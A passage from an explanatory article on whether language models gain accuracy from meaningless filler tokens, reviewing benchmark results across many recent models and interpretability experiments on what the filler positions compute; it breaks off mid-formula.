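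Extra positions are of little use to a model that cannot do the calculation. Wei and colleagues also asked LaMDA whether a coin that starts heads up is still heads up after each of two people either flips it or leaves it alone. LaMDA scored 49.0% with an immediate answer and 50.7% with dots, about the same as guessing, but 99.6% with written steps. The task involves at most two flips, so the model is unlikely to have failed for lack of room to compute. Similarly, the model in Lanham and colleagues' study scored 28% on AQuA without written steps, where guessing among five choices gives 20%.

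A small model can learn to use filler on one narrow task, but a model trained on general text might first need a certain size or level of skill. One reader of Sachan's post proposed that GPT-4 was just large enough to have learned to use filler. The commenter who had objected to filler found this explanation too convenient, because Claude 2 was not far behind GPT-4 in ability but showed no gain from filler.

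**Sensitivity.** A test can also miss a real gain of a few points. If a model that solves about 17% of problems is tested on 907 problems with filler and a different 907 without, chance alone could produce a difference of more than three points. Using the same problems in both conditions reduces this noise, because only problems whose result changes affect the comparison.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, used such a paired test on newer models and also retested two of Sachan's. With a count from 1 to 300 as filler, GPT-4's accuracy on 907 mostly easy competition questions went from 16.6% to 16.9%, and GPT-3.5's went from 10.9% to 10.6%. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of just under two points for each change, so a small gain is still possible, but neither model gained anywhere near as much on these problems as the 10 points Sachan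 found on GSM8K. On 600 generated arithmetic problems, with a count to 100, GPT-4 went from 10.5% to 10.3% and GPT-3.5 stayed at 6.7%.

This makes it unlikely that a large gain in GPT-3.5 went undetected because of low sensitivity, and it suggests that GPT-4 had no general ability to use filler on math problems. It does not directly contradict the GSM8K result, because Greenblatt used different problems and put the filler in the prompt, whereas Sachan had GPT-4 write it.

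## Later language models that gain from filler without being trained to

Several newer off-the-shelf models gained clearly from filler in the same paired tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, solved 45.2% of the competition problems when answering immediately and 51.0% after a count from 1 to 300. A difference this large would occur by chance about four times in ten million. Two studies from 2026 found gains on other tasks and in open models, but also many cases of no gain and a few large losses.

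### Competition problems and nested arithmetic

Greenblatt built two sets of problems for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. One consists of 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions, each with six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99. An example is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division rounded down. Five of the six operations have to follow one another. Multiplying −35 by 23 gives −805, dividing by 30 gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting that from 133 gives 2,034. Only the 133, which is 77 + 56, doesn't have to wait for another result.

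The other set contains 907 competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the rest from Hungarian high school contests. One problem is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (the answer is 105). Greenblatt avoided better-known contests because Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of their problems immediately, however hard they were, which suggests that it had memorized them. On this set, its accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty increased.

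In each prompt, Greenblatt included ten other problems with their answers but no steps, and told the model to reply with only a number. Greenblatt compared the model's immediate answers with its answers when the prompt also had a line of counting after the problem, up to 300 for the competition problems and up to 100 for arithmetic. Greenblatt also tested repeating the problem so that it appeared five times, or ten times for arithmetic.

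| Model | Competition: immediate | Filler | Repeats | Arithmetic: immediate | Filler | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
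| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

The Claude and Gemini models in the table gained six to seven points from filler on the competition problems, and all but Gemini 3 Pro gained eight to fourteen on arithmetic. The two-point gains of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 on the competition problems are much less certain. Their p-values are 0.049 and 0.031, and Greenblatt made 34 such comparisons, so one or two values that low would be likely even if filler had no effect. Neither model gained significantly on arithmetic, and Qwen3-235B did not gain significantly on either set.

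Most of the benefit comes from the first few tokens. On arithmetic, counting to 30 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 9.7 points, counting to 100 by 11.9, and counting to 1,000 by 8.7. Other models' accuracy also rose and then declined slightly.

Repeating the problem helped the Opus models about as much as filler did, but it helped some other models much more than filler. GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points on arithmetic from repeats and only 1.2 from filler. Repeats, like the repeated input in 2SUM-Transform, are not strictly filler, and a model may be able to use them without having learned to divide work among identical tokens.

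Gemini 3 Pro's score on arithmetic fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, though the same model gained from filler on the competition problems and from repeats on arithmetic. Filler may have badly disrupted its calculations, but the drop could also come from how Greenblatt tested the model. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt started its reply for it and, in a later study, counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. In that study, some amounts of filler made Gemini models return reasoning much more often. If the same happened on arithmetic, part of the drop would come from rejected responses rather than wrong answers.

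### Is it the filler or the wording?

Filler might help by changing how the model interprets the request. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the longer prompt could simply signal a situation in which a correct answer is expected. Greenblatt therefore varied the wording for Opus 4.5 on the competition problems:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| Filler, announced as extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
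| Filler, announced as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| Filler, not announced | 50.4% |
| Filler announced but not given | 45.8% |

Prompts that announced filler but contained none added only 0.6 points, so the announcement does not explain the gain. This control avoids a weakness of Sachan's 2023 experiment, in which the filler prompts also contained an extra instruction. The filler itself could still change the model's behavior in some way other than by giving it room to compute.

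Moving the filler is a stronger test because it keeps the tokens the same. Baherwani and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the word "pause" repeated either before or after the question. Filler after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points on four-digit multiplication and 6.7 points on nested arithmetic. Filler before the question changed accuracy by +1.6 and −1.6 points respectively, which is within the noise. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks tested different models and also found no gain on their tasks when filler came before the question.

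If the gain came only from having a longer or stranger prompt, filler would have helped both before and after the question. The difference fits the idea that models work on the problem at the filler positions, since attention only runs backward and filler placed before the question cannot use information from it. But this may not fully explain the gain in every model. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B kept its gain on multiplication even when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them.

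### Facts that build on one another

Filler also helps models combine facts they have learned. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models chained questions. One question was about the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches the atomic number of selenium. The model has to recall that selenium is element 34, that Kansas was the 34th state, and that its motto is "Ad astra per aspera", without writing down the first two results.

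Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-step questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-step ones. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

The models can recall the individual facts but have difficulty connecting them. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the individual steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

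Gemini may have reasoned without the interface reporting it. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the results at slightly under 10%. Responses were limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and allowing much longer responses did not change the results substantially. Gemini 3 Pro also failed on four-step questions, which suggests that it was not using hidden reasoning.

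Filler adds no depth, but this is a limitation only when a chain needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform. A large model may have enough layers for three lookups and still fail when it has to answer immediately, for instance because it retrieves the first fact too late for the remaining layers to use it. Extra positions could then give the model more chances to complete the chain within the same number of layers. Greenblatt made the same point about the arithmetic problems, which are also quite serial.

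Greenblatt also tested questions whose facts the model can look up in parallel, such as the sum of a composer's age at death and the number of symphonies another composer wrote. Models did better at adding several facts than at chaining the same number, and filler substantially improved their addition too. Easy tasks leave little room for improvement, and on sums of two facts Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.7% without filler and 89.0% with it. One harder question asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in 20% of attempts without filler and 80% with it.

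### Four tasks on open models

Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, on four kinds of problem. Three require the model to recall facts. In the fourth, a system of equations, all the numbers are in the prompt. A typical problem sets bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, then asks for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables.

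Each prompt contained five solved examples with filler in them. With filler after the question, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter in a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
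| System of equations | See above | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations because it did much worse than DeepSeek V3 on the original. The two columns in that row are therefore not comparable, but accuracy roughly doubles in each.

DeepSeek V3 gained only three points on sums of two facts, but with counting filler, 135 of 1,500 problems (9%) went from wrong to right, which means many others must have gone from right to wrong. Filler changes which problems the model gets right, and the net gain can be small even when many answers change.

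Kimi K2.5, a later version trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing, also gained from filler when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning. Its score rose from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on systems of equations. Training a model to write out its reasoning therefore does not necessarily remove its ability to use filler. Not all models of this size gain much from filler. A Qwen 3 model with 480 billion weights gained about four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

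### Filler that the model writes

In most of these tests, the researchers inserted the filler. Brauer and colleagues also had Kimi K2.5 write the filler itself. They gave it examples in which filler came directly before the answer and told it not to reason in words. In 1,300 attempts at systems of equations, the model followed the format 71% of the time. It left out the filler dots in 21% of attempts, wrote the wrong number of them in 7%, and reasoned in words in 1%.

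When the model followed the format, it scored 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25, compared with 28.7% without filler. Excluding attempts that didn't follow the format could bias this comparison if the model followed it more often on easy problems. But a large bias is unlikely, because the score with counting is close to the 46% the model reached when the researchers supplied the filler.

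Opus 4.5 also did about as well with filler it wrote as with filler it was given. In experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, its multiplication score rose 10.2 points when it wrote the word "pause" repeatedly and 8.9 points when the researchers inserted the words. On arithmetic, the gains were 7.7 and 6.7 points. These differences are small enough to be noise.

### Which tokens work

If filler helped only by adding positions, any meaningless token should work equally well. This is nearly true for Opus 4.5. Greenblatt found that it solved 51% of the competition problems with counting, 50% with repeated ellipses and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text. Brauer and colleagues found that dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains when the task was to add a number to a fact. Scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse, although they still seem to have beaten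 an immediate answer.

Baherwani and colleagues tested a broader set of 17 kinds of filler, including counting, Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, random numbers, lists of animals, colors and US states, and random strings. Almost every kind improved Opus 4.5's performance on both multiplication and nested arithmetic, and none hurt it. Counting helped most, while random strings helped only on nested arithmetic.

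The effect of filler varied much more for Qwen3-235B. All 17 kinds of filler helped it count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped with nested arithmetic, where it got only about one problem in ten right. On multiplication, which kinds helped depended on whether the prompt contained solved examples. Without examples, random numbers and digits of pi were among the most harmful. With ten examples, they were among the most helpful, and the kinds that had worked best without examples became harmful.

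The reversal is striking, but the order of the fillers matters less when the prompt contains examples, because their effects are then more alike. With filler about 100 tokens long, the effects of the 17 kinds had a standard deviation of 5.2 points without examples and 1.2 points with ten. At one of the other lengths, only 4 of the 17 kinds helped without examples, but all 17 helped with two, ten or twenty.

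Examples may help because they show the model that an answer should follow the filler. Without them, the model could mistake a row of random digits for part of the problem or the start of a longer text. Filler can therefore lower accuracy by disrupting the answer format, not necessarily the model's ability to calculate. When Qwen3.5-397B, a newer and larger model, received lists of animals, fruits or colors, it produced long outputs instead of short answers, and its multiplication accuracy fell from 90.6% to about zero, even with ten examples. Fibonacci numbers didn't cause this problem and raised its accuracy by 1.5 points.

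### Thirteen models on two tasks

Baherwani and colleagues gave thirteen models ten solved examples and a count from 1 to 100. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 problems per task, first with an immediate answer and then with filler. An asterisk marks models whose interface did not let the researchers start the answer themselves.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Change | Four-digit multiplication | Change |
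|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% → 91.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% → 72.8% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | +11.2 | 71.8% → 81.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | +10.7 | 96.0% → 97.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | +8.7 | 61.0% → 65.8% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% → 26.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% → 30.9% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% → 99.9% | +0.1 | 98.5% → 100.0% | +1.5 |
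| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | −1.8 | 70.6% → 77.9% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | −0.6 | 92.0% → 95.1% | +3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | +0.6 | 77.0% → 82.7% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | +0.2 | 31.5% → 35.8% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | +1.5 | 42.2% → 39.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | −2.9 | 99.3% → 99.2% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | −1.3 | 69.6% → 69.2% | −0.4 |

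The 30-point gain of Opus 4.6 is mostly an artifact. When asked for a count, the model wrote out explicit reasoning in about 90% of its outputs, and Baherwani and colleagues discarded those. Because the model tends to reason on harder problems, the remaining 10% were mostly easy ones. The researchers could measure the same effect in Opus 4.5. When it reasoned in 61% of its outputs, its other answers were 67.4% correct. When they started the answer for it, which nearly eliminated the reasoning, it scored 57% to 58%. The paper's headline figure of up to 13 points excludes Opus 4.6.

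Many of the smaller changes may be noise. The paper gives a margin of 1.6 points for Opus 4.5's 45.8% accuracy and describes such margins as 95% confidence intervals, but with 1,000 problems, 1.6 points is one standard error and the 95% margin would be about 3.1 points. For accuracies near 50%, a change of less than about four points is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, unless a paired comparison on the same problems shows it more clearly.

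### Why the results differ

Greenblatt's study and the one by Baherwani and colleagues got similar results on nearly the same test. Both used nested arithmetic with ten examples and a count to 100 as filler, but they generated their problems separately. Opus 4.5 gained 11.9 points in one study and 11.2 in the other, GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 and 3.0, and Qwen3-235B lost 1.2 and 1.3. The larger disagreements between studies must therefore come mainly from differences in models, tasks and prompts.

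A model's accuracy without filler explains some of the cases where filler helps little or not at all. GPT-5.5 has almost no room to improve on either task because it already solves nearly every problem. At the other extreme, Qwen3.5-397B got no multiplication problems right without examples, and no kind of filler changed that.

Between these extremes, a model's accuracy without filler poorly predicts how much it gains from filler. DeepSeek V3.2 solved slightly more of the nested arithmetic problems than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without filler (34.5% against 31.5%), but Sonnet gained 8.7 points with filler and DeepSeek did not gain. Some other difference between the models must matter, such as their training or architecture.

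The task matters just as much. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 had similar accuracy on the competition problems (28.2%) and the systems of equations (31.1%), but filler added 2 points on the competition problems and 30 on the equations. It brought no significant gain on nested arithmetic. The difficulty of each step may explain these differences. In the equations, the model only has to double or triple a small number and add or subtract another. In nested arithmetic, it may have to multiply two-digit numbers and divide the result, and intermediate values can run into the thousands. If a model often gets individual steps wrong, extra positions will not help it much. Nested expressions that use only the easy operations from the equations would test this explanation.

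A task that is easier to run in parallel does not necessarily gain more from filler. Of Brauer and colleagues' tasks, the sum of two facts is the most obviously parallel, because the model can look up both at once. DeepSeek V3 gained least on this task and most on the equations, where each value depends on the one before. But the equations involve only four operations in a row and the model has about 60 layers, so the model may still be able to solve them in one forward pass. The theory does not predict which chains of that length a model has learned to handle.

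Simple addition was also a more useful test than Pfau and colleagues had expected. DeepSeek V3 gained 18 points from filler on problems where the addition is easy but the model must first recall a fact to get one of the numbers.

The prompt can determine whether filler helps, even with the same model and task. In one set of runs without examples in the prompt, counting raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. With ten examples, its accuracy when answering immediately rose to around 70%, and counting no longer helped. The table of thirteen models therefore shows only that Qwen3-235B did not use the filler with the prompt tested there, not that it is unable to use filler.

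Scores can also depend on how a model is run. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on multiplication through an outside provider but 90.6% when Baherwani and colleagues ran it themselves. That difference is larger than most of the filler gains in the table, so comparisons within a model are much more reliable than comparisons between models.

### The newest models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a filler test on a model released since August 2026. Such a test would need harder problems than earlier tests used, because GPT-5.5 already solves almost all of their nested arithmetic and multiplication problems when it answers immediately.

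Models have continued to improve at answering immediately. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts per prompt and no filler. One question involves a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model must name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. When the prompt named the city, Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt identified the city through a chain of clues starting from Einstein's birthplace, Astra was right 20% of the time and Sol never.

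The comparison is informal, because Subramani wrote the prompts by hand and selected the most instructive for closer discussion. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suspects that the looping helps it retrieve one fact after another. Looping adds depth, which filler cannot do, so Astra's strong immediate answers do not show whether it would also gain from filler.

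## What happens at the filler positions of pretrained models

A model that answers better after a row of dots may have worked on the problem at the dots. But the dots also make the prompt longer, move the answer further from the question and take up some of the model's attention. Any of these effects could change the answer even if the model calculates nothing at the dots. Two studies from 2026 examined this inside open models and got different results. *Reading Between the Dots* found the numbers needed for the answer at the filler positions of two large models, and showed for one of them that changing what these positions hold changes the answer. Baherwani and colleagues found that a third model kept its gain on multiplication even when its filler positions could not access the question.

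### Where the answer position looks

At each position, a model's attention gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. Summing the weights over each part of the prompt shows how much the model draws on the question, the filler and the rest. Brauer and colleagues did this for DeepSeek V3 on 100 problems such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93". With or without filler, 70% to 90% of the attention from the position that produces the answer went to the instructions and the solved examples.

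Filler changed how the model divided the rest of its attention. Without dots, attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With dots, it fell to 3% or 4% in that layer, and the filler received 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. The dots gave 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later dots gave about 20% to earlier ones. Information could therefore travel from the question through the filler to the answer.

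Jang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the small model Gemma 3 4B, on a single medical question chosen because the model answered it correctly only with filler. Some filler positions attended strongly to the word "kinase" in the question, and in layer 23 of 34 they attended strongly to the correct option.

Attention weights show which positions a token could draw information from, but not what information it receives. Because the weights must add up to 100%, any added token takes some attention from the others. Language models also tend to direct surplus attention to tokens that contribute almost nothing, called attention sinks, and the dots could be among them.

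### Reading numbers at the dots

The *logit lens*, which Bharadwaj applied to the small 3SUM model, gives a rough idea of what a position holds. After its last layer, a model multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to vectors from earlier layers. This can work because all layers write to the same residual stream, though the results are unreliable in early layers.

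Brauer and colleagues applied the lens to questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", with ten dots before the answer. They looked for the two atomic numbers (74 and 6) and their sum (80), and counted how often each was the highest-scoring number. For the 244 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, each value was easiest to read at a different place:

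| Value | Position | Layer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second number | A dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first number appears early in the row and the second later, but at nearly the same depth in the network. This suggests that the model looks up the two facts in parallel at different positions, then adds the numbers in later layers. Without filler, the sum was again easy to read at the answer position, but the two numbers gave a weaker signal and were not clearly separated.

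The first number is clearer at the label than at any dot, so some of the work takes place before the first dot. The label is also filler because it is the same for every problem.

When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was not. The missing sum is partly expected, because a model about to give another answer will not score the correct one highest in its last layers. Finding the two numbers is more informative, because it shows that the model had usually retrieved both facts and then failed to add them.

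These analyses used models compressed to about four bits per weight. The numbers were about as easy to read in a more precise version of DeepSeek V3, though the clearest position for the second number moved four places. All three values appeared at the same positions and layers with a different lens, which accounts for how later layers would transform a vector.

### Moving the contents of the dots

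To test whether DeepSeek V3 uses the numbers that can be read at its dots, Brauer and colleagues swapped the dots' keys and values between prompts. Each layer computes keys and values at every position; attention compares the keys with queries and copies the values. The model stores both so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Information from a dot reaches later positions only through its keys and values, so replacing them in every layer replaces everything that later positions can get from the dot.

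The first test used 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. For example, one question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the other for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93, which is 162. While the model worked on the first question (the target), the researchers replaced the stored keys and values at its 100 dots with those from the second (the donor). This raised the donor's answer from 96th to 11th among all tokens, ranked by how likely the model was to produce them next. The donor's answer became the model's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of pairs where the model had solved the donor question but not the target.

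The dots must carry information about the particular question, because the exchange favors the donor's answer. If they only absorbed surplus attention or added distance, dots from one question would work as well as those from another, and the exchange would not have this effect. The model can also draw on the target question, which remains in the prompt, and in most pairs it did not switch to the donor's answer.

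The result was similar for systems of equations, where the model works out every value from numbers in the prompt. Across 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The exchange changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs, but only 6.4% of pairs ended with the donor's answer. Most of the changes produced some other number, so the exchange disrupted the calculation more often than it transferred the donor's answer.

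These exchanges don't show what form the information takes. The dots might hold the looked-up age, or just a copy of the name from the question, which the model uses to look up the age later. A more selective test makes the first explanation more likely. For sums of two atomic numbers, the researchers built 405 pairs that differ only in the first element, and used the logit lens to find the positions where the first number was readable in more than 15% of correctly answered questions. They found 12 such positions among the 53 in the filler region (50 dots and three formatting tokens).

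| Positions exchanged | Ranks gained by the donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the first number is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 | 0% |

The 12 positions account for 93% of the full effect on the rank. For the second number, 16 positions account for 85%. The model therefore gets most of its information about a number from the positions where the lens finds that number. These positions could also hold a copy of the element's name, so the test does not completely separate the two explanations.

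### Finding the values without knowing them

In the lens results above, the researchers knew which numbers to look for and could report the layer and position where each was clearest. With thousands of combinations of layer and position, some apparent matches could be accidents. Brauer and colleagues therefore also tried to recover the values without using the correct ones:

1. Run the model on a question and apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
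2. Subtract each token's average score over all questions at that layer and position, which removes tokens that appear whatever the question is.
3. Add up what remains over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

The table shows how often the right value was among the top two tokens in the list, and how often it was among the top two guesses of the better judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly. For sums of two facts, both numbers had to be in the top two.

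| Task | Model | Top two tokens | Judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

With the judge, recovery ranged from 82% to 94%. When the judge received the list from a different question, it was right about 1% of the time, so it was not just guessing values common in the task.

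The judge helps most with sums of two facts, because the lists contain words as well as numbers. One list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "Np", 93 and 5. Boron has atomic number 5 and neptunium, whose symbol is Np, has 93, so the judge can use the words to tell which numbers matter. When the researchers kept only the numbers, the judge's success rate for DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as without a judge.

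Brauer and colleagues also left the words in but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. The judge still named both correct numbers in 39.2% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2. They conclude that the judge chooses numbers from the list rather than generating them. That seems true in most cases, but a judge that sees "Np" can also supply 93 from its own knowledge. The elements' names are already in the question, so finding them at the dots shows only that information from the question has reached the dots. For this task, the lower figures without a judge are therefore better evidence that the model has looked up the numbers.

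The other tasks avoid this problem. In the letter task, the question does not contain the name of the city or element, so the name appears at the filler positions only because the model looked it up. The equations contain only invented variable names and numbers, and the judge adds almost nothing. The target there is an intermediate value, and when it was not the top number, the top number was usually the next value in the same calculation.

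The lists also help locate errors. For sums of two facts with ten dots, the correct sum was among the top ten numbers in 54% of the questions that DeepSeek V3 got right and 15% of those it got wrong. The two atomic numbers were easier to find when the model was wrong, perhaps because the sum took one of the top places less often. In questions about capitals, by contrast, the city's name was harder to find when the answer was wrong, so the model had sometimes failed to retrieve it.

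The same method worked on Kimi K2.5 with its written reasoning suppressed. Both atomic numbers were among the top two in 80.6% of correct answers. But a single word or number can express the intermediate values in all of these tasks. The lens would miss calculations that the model stores in a form unrelated to its vocabulary.

### One pass spread over several positions

A model could use a row of dots as an invisible scratchpad, computing one step at the first dot, the next at the second, and so on. To test this, Brauer and colleagues compared three ways of solving systems of equations with DeepSeek V3, on 500 problems each. They used the logit lens to see where each value in the chain appears.

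- With an immediate answer, all the values appear at the answer position. Earlier values appear in earlier layers and the final answer in the last ones.
- With 25 dots, the values appear in the same order from layer to layer, but spread over the dots.
- With written steps, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

Computation over filler tokens therefore looks more like one ordinary pass through the layers, spread over more positions, than like a written derivation. This is expected if filler tokens add width but not depth.

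The comparison does not explain why spreading out the pass nearly doubles accuracy on this task. Perhaps the values interfere with one another when they share the vector at the answer position. The evidence is limited to averaged pictures for one model and one task, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that the two methods use different algorithms.

### A gain without access to the question

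The strongest evidence against calculation at the filler positions comes from *attention masking*, which prevents some positions from attending to others. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B four-digit multiplication problems without solved examples and used counting as filler. In one condition, they stopped the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question.

| Condition | Accuracy |
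|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 57.3% |
| Counting | 60.9% |
| Counting, with no access to earlier text | 60.7% |

Under the mask, the vectors at the filler positions depend only on the filler, so they are practically the same for every problem. They cannot contain a partial product of the two numbers, yet almost all of the gain remains.

A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems could be partly noise, but another set of runs, in which immediate answers were only about 42% correct, showed the same result more clearly. In those runs, counting added between 5 and 9 points. Accuracy was 49.5% when the filler could not attend to the question and 48.8% when it could not attend to any earlier text. The model may still do some useful work at the filler positions when they can attend to the question, but the gain does not require it.

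Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler redistributes attention or that the changed positions matter. The filler could also act as a cue. Solved examples raise this model's accuracy too, though they are unlikely to teach it multiplication. Counting before the answer may provide part of the same benefit, which would explain why it no longer helps when solved examples are included.

A cue may not explain everything, because random numbers still raised accuracy from about 64% to between 66% and 68% when the prompt contained ten examples. Masking the question did not remove this gain either. The differences between the masks are too small to show which connections matter.

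### Comparing two kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues also studied why some fillers work better than others. On a task where Qwen3-235B counts the variables in a piece of code, a list of animals helps much more than Fibonacci numbers. The start of the filler seems to matter most. When they combined 50 tokens of each, putting the animals first recovered most of the benefit of using only animals, while putting the Fibonacci numbers first gave worse results than using only Fibonacci numbers.

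They then used *activation patching*, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another. They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers and replaced the residual stream at all filler positions in a given layer with vectors from the run with animals. A recovery of 100% means accuracy rose to the level reached with animals.

| Layer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
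| Recovery | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

Patching anywhere in the first 30 or so layers recovered more than 90% of the difference, and the researchers conclude that the benefit originates in early layers. But a vector in layer 0 is still little more than the token itself, so patching there amounts to replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals in the input and running the model normally. We should therefore expect high recovery in the earliest layers wherever the useful calculation takes place. The later decline is more informative. By layer 70, changing the filler no longer helps, probably because later positions have already copied the useful information from it.

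*Linear probing* tests whether a position holds information about the answer by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's vectors. Here the probe was trained to predict the correct count from the average vector over the filler, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. In layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with animal names as filler, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler. The vectors at the animal names thus contain more information about the answer than the vectors in the other two conditions, and this difference appears from layer 15 onward.

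That result would be consistent with calculation at the filler positions, but the model may not use the information a probe can find there. The patching and probing experiments also mainly explain why animals work better than Fibonacci numbers, and leave open why filler works better than an immediate answer. Baherwani and colleagues report no masking experiment on this task that would show whether the filler positions need access to the question.

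Some differences between kinds of filler arise only because one kind makes the model break the answer format. For example, lists of animals made Qwen3.5-397B produce long outputs on multiplication, and replacing a quarter of the Fibonacci numbers with animal names was enough to cause this. Filler that keeps a model to the format could also raise its score without helping it calculate.

### Filler placed before the question

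Filler can also change how a model processes the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted rows of slashes between the general instructions and the question. The slashes came before the question, so the model could not use their positions to work on the answer. Average accuracy still rose slightly in all six open models they tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 72.3% to 74.6%.

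The explanation starts with attention in the first layer. The slashes take a small share of the attention that each token in the question would otherwise give to other tokens. Because the slashes are identical, what attention copies from them is nearly the same everywhere. The result at each token of the question is therefore

new output = λ × old output + b,

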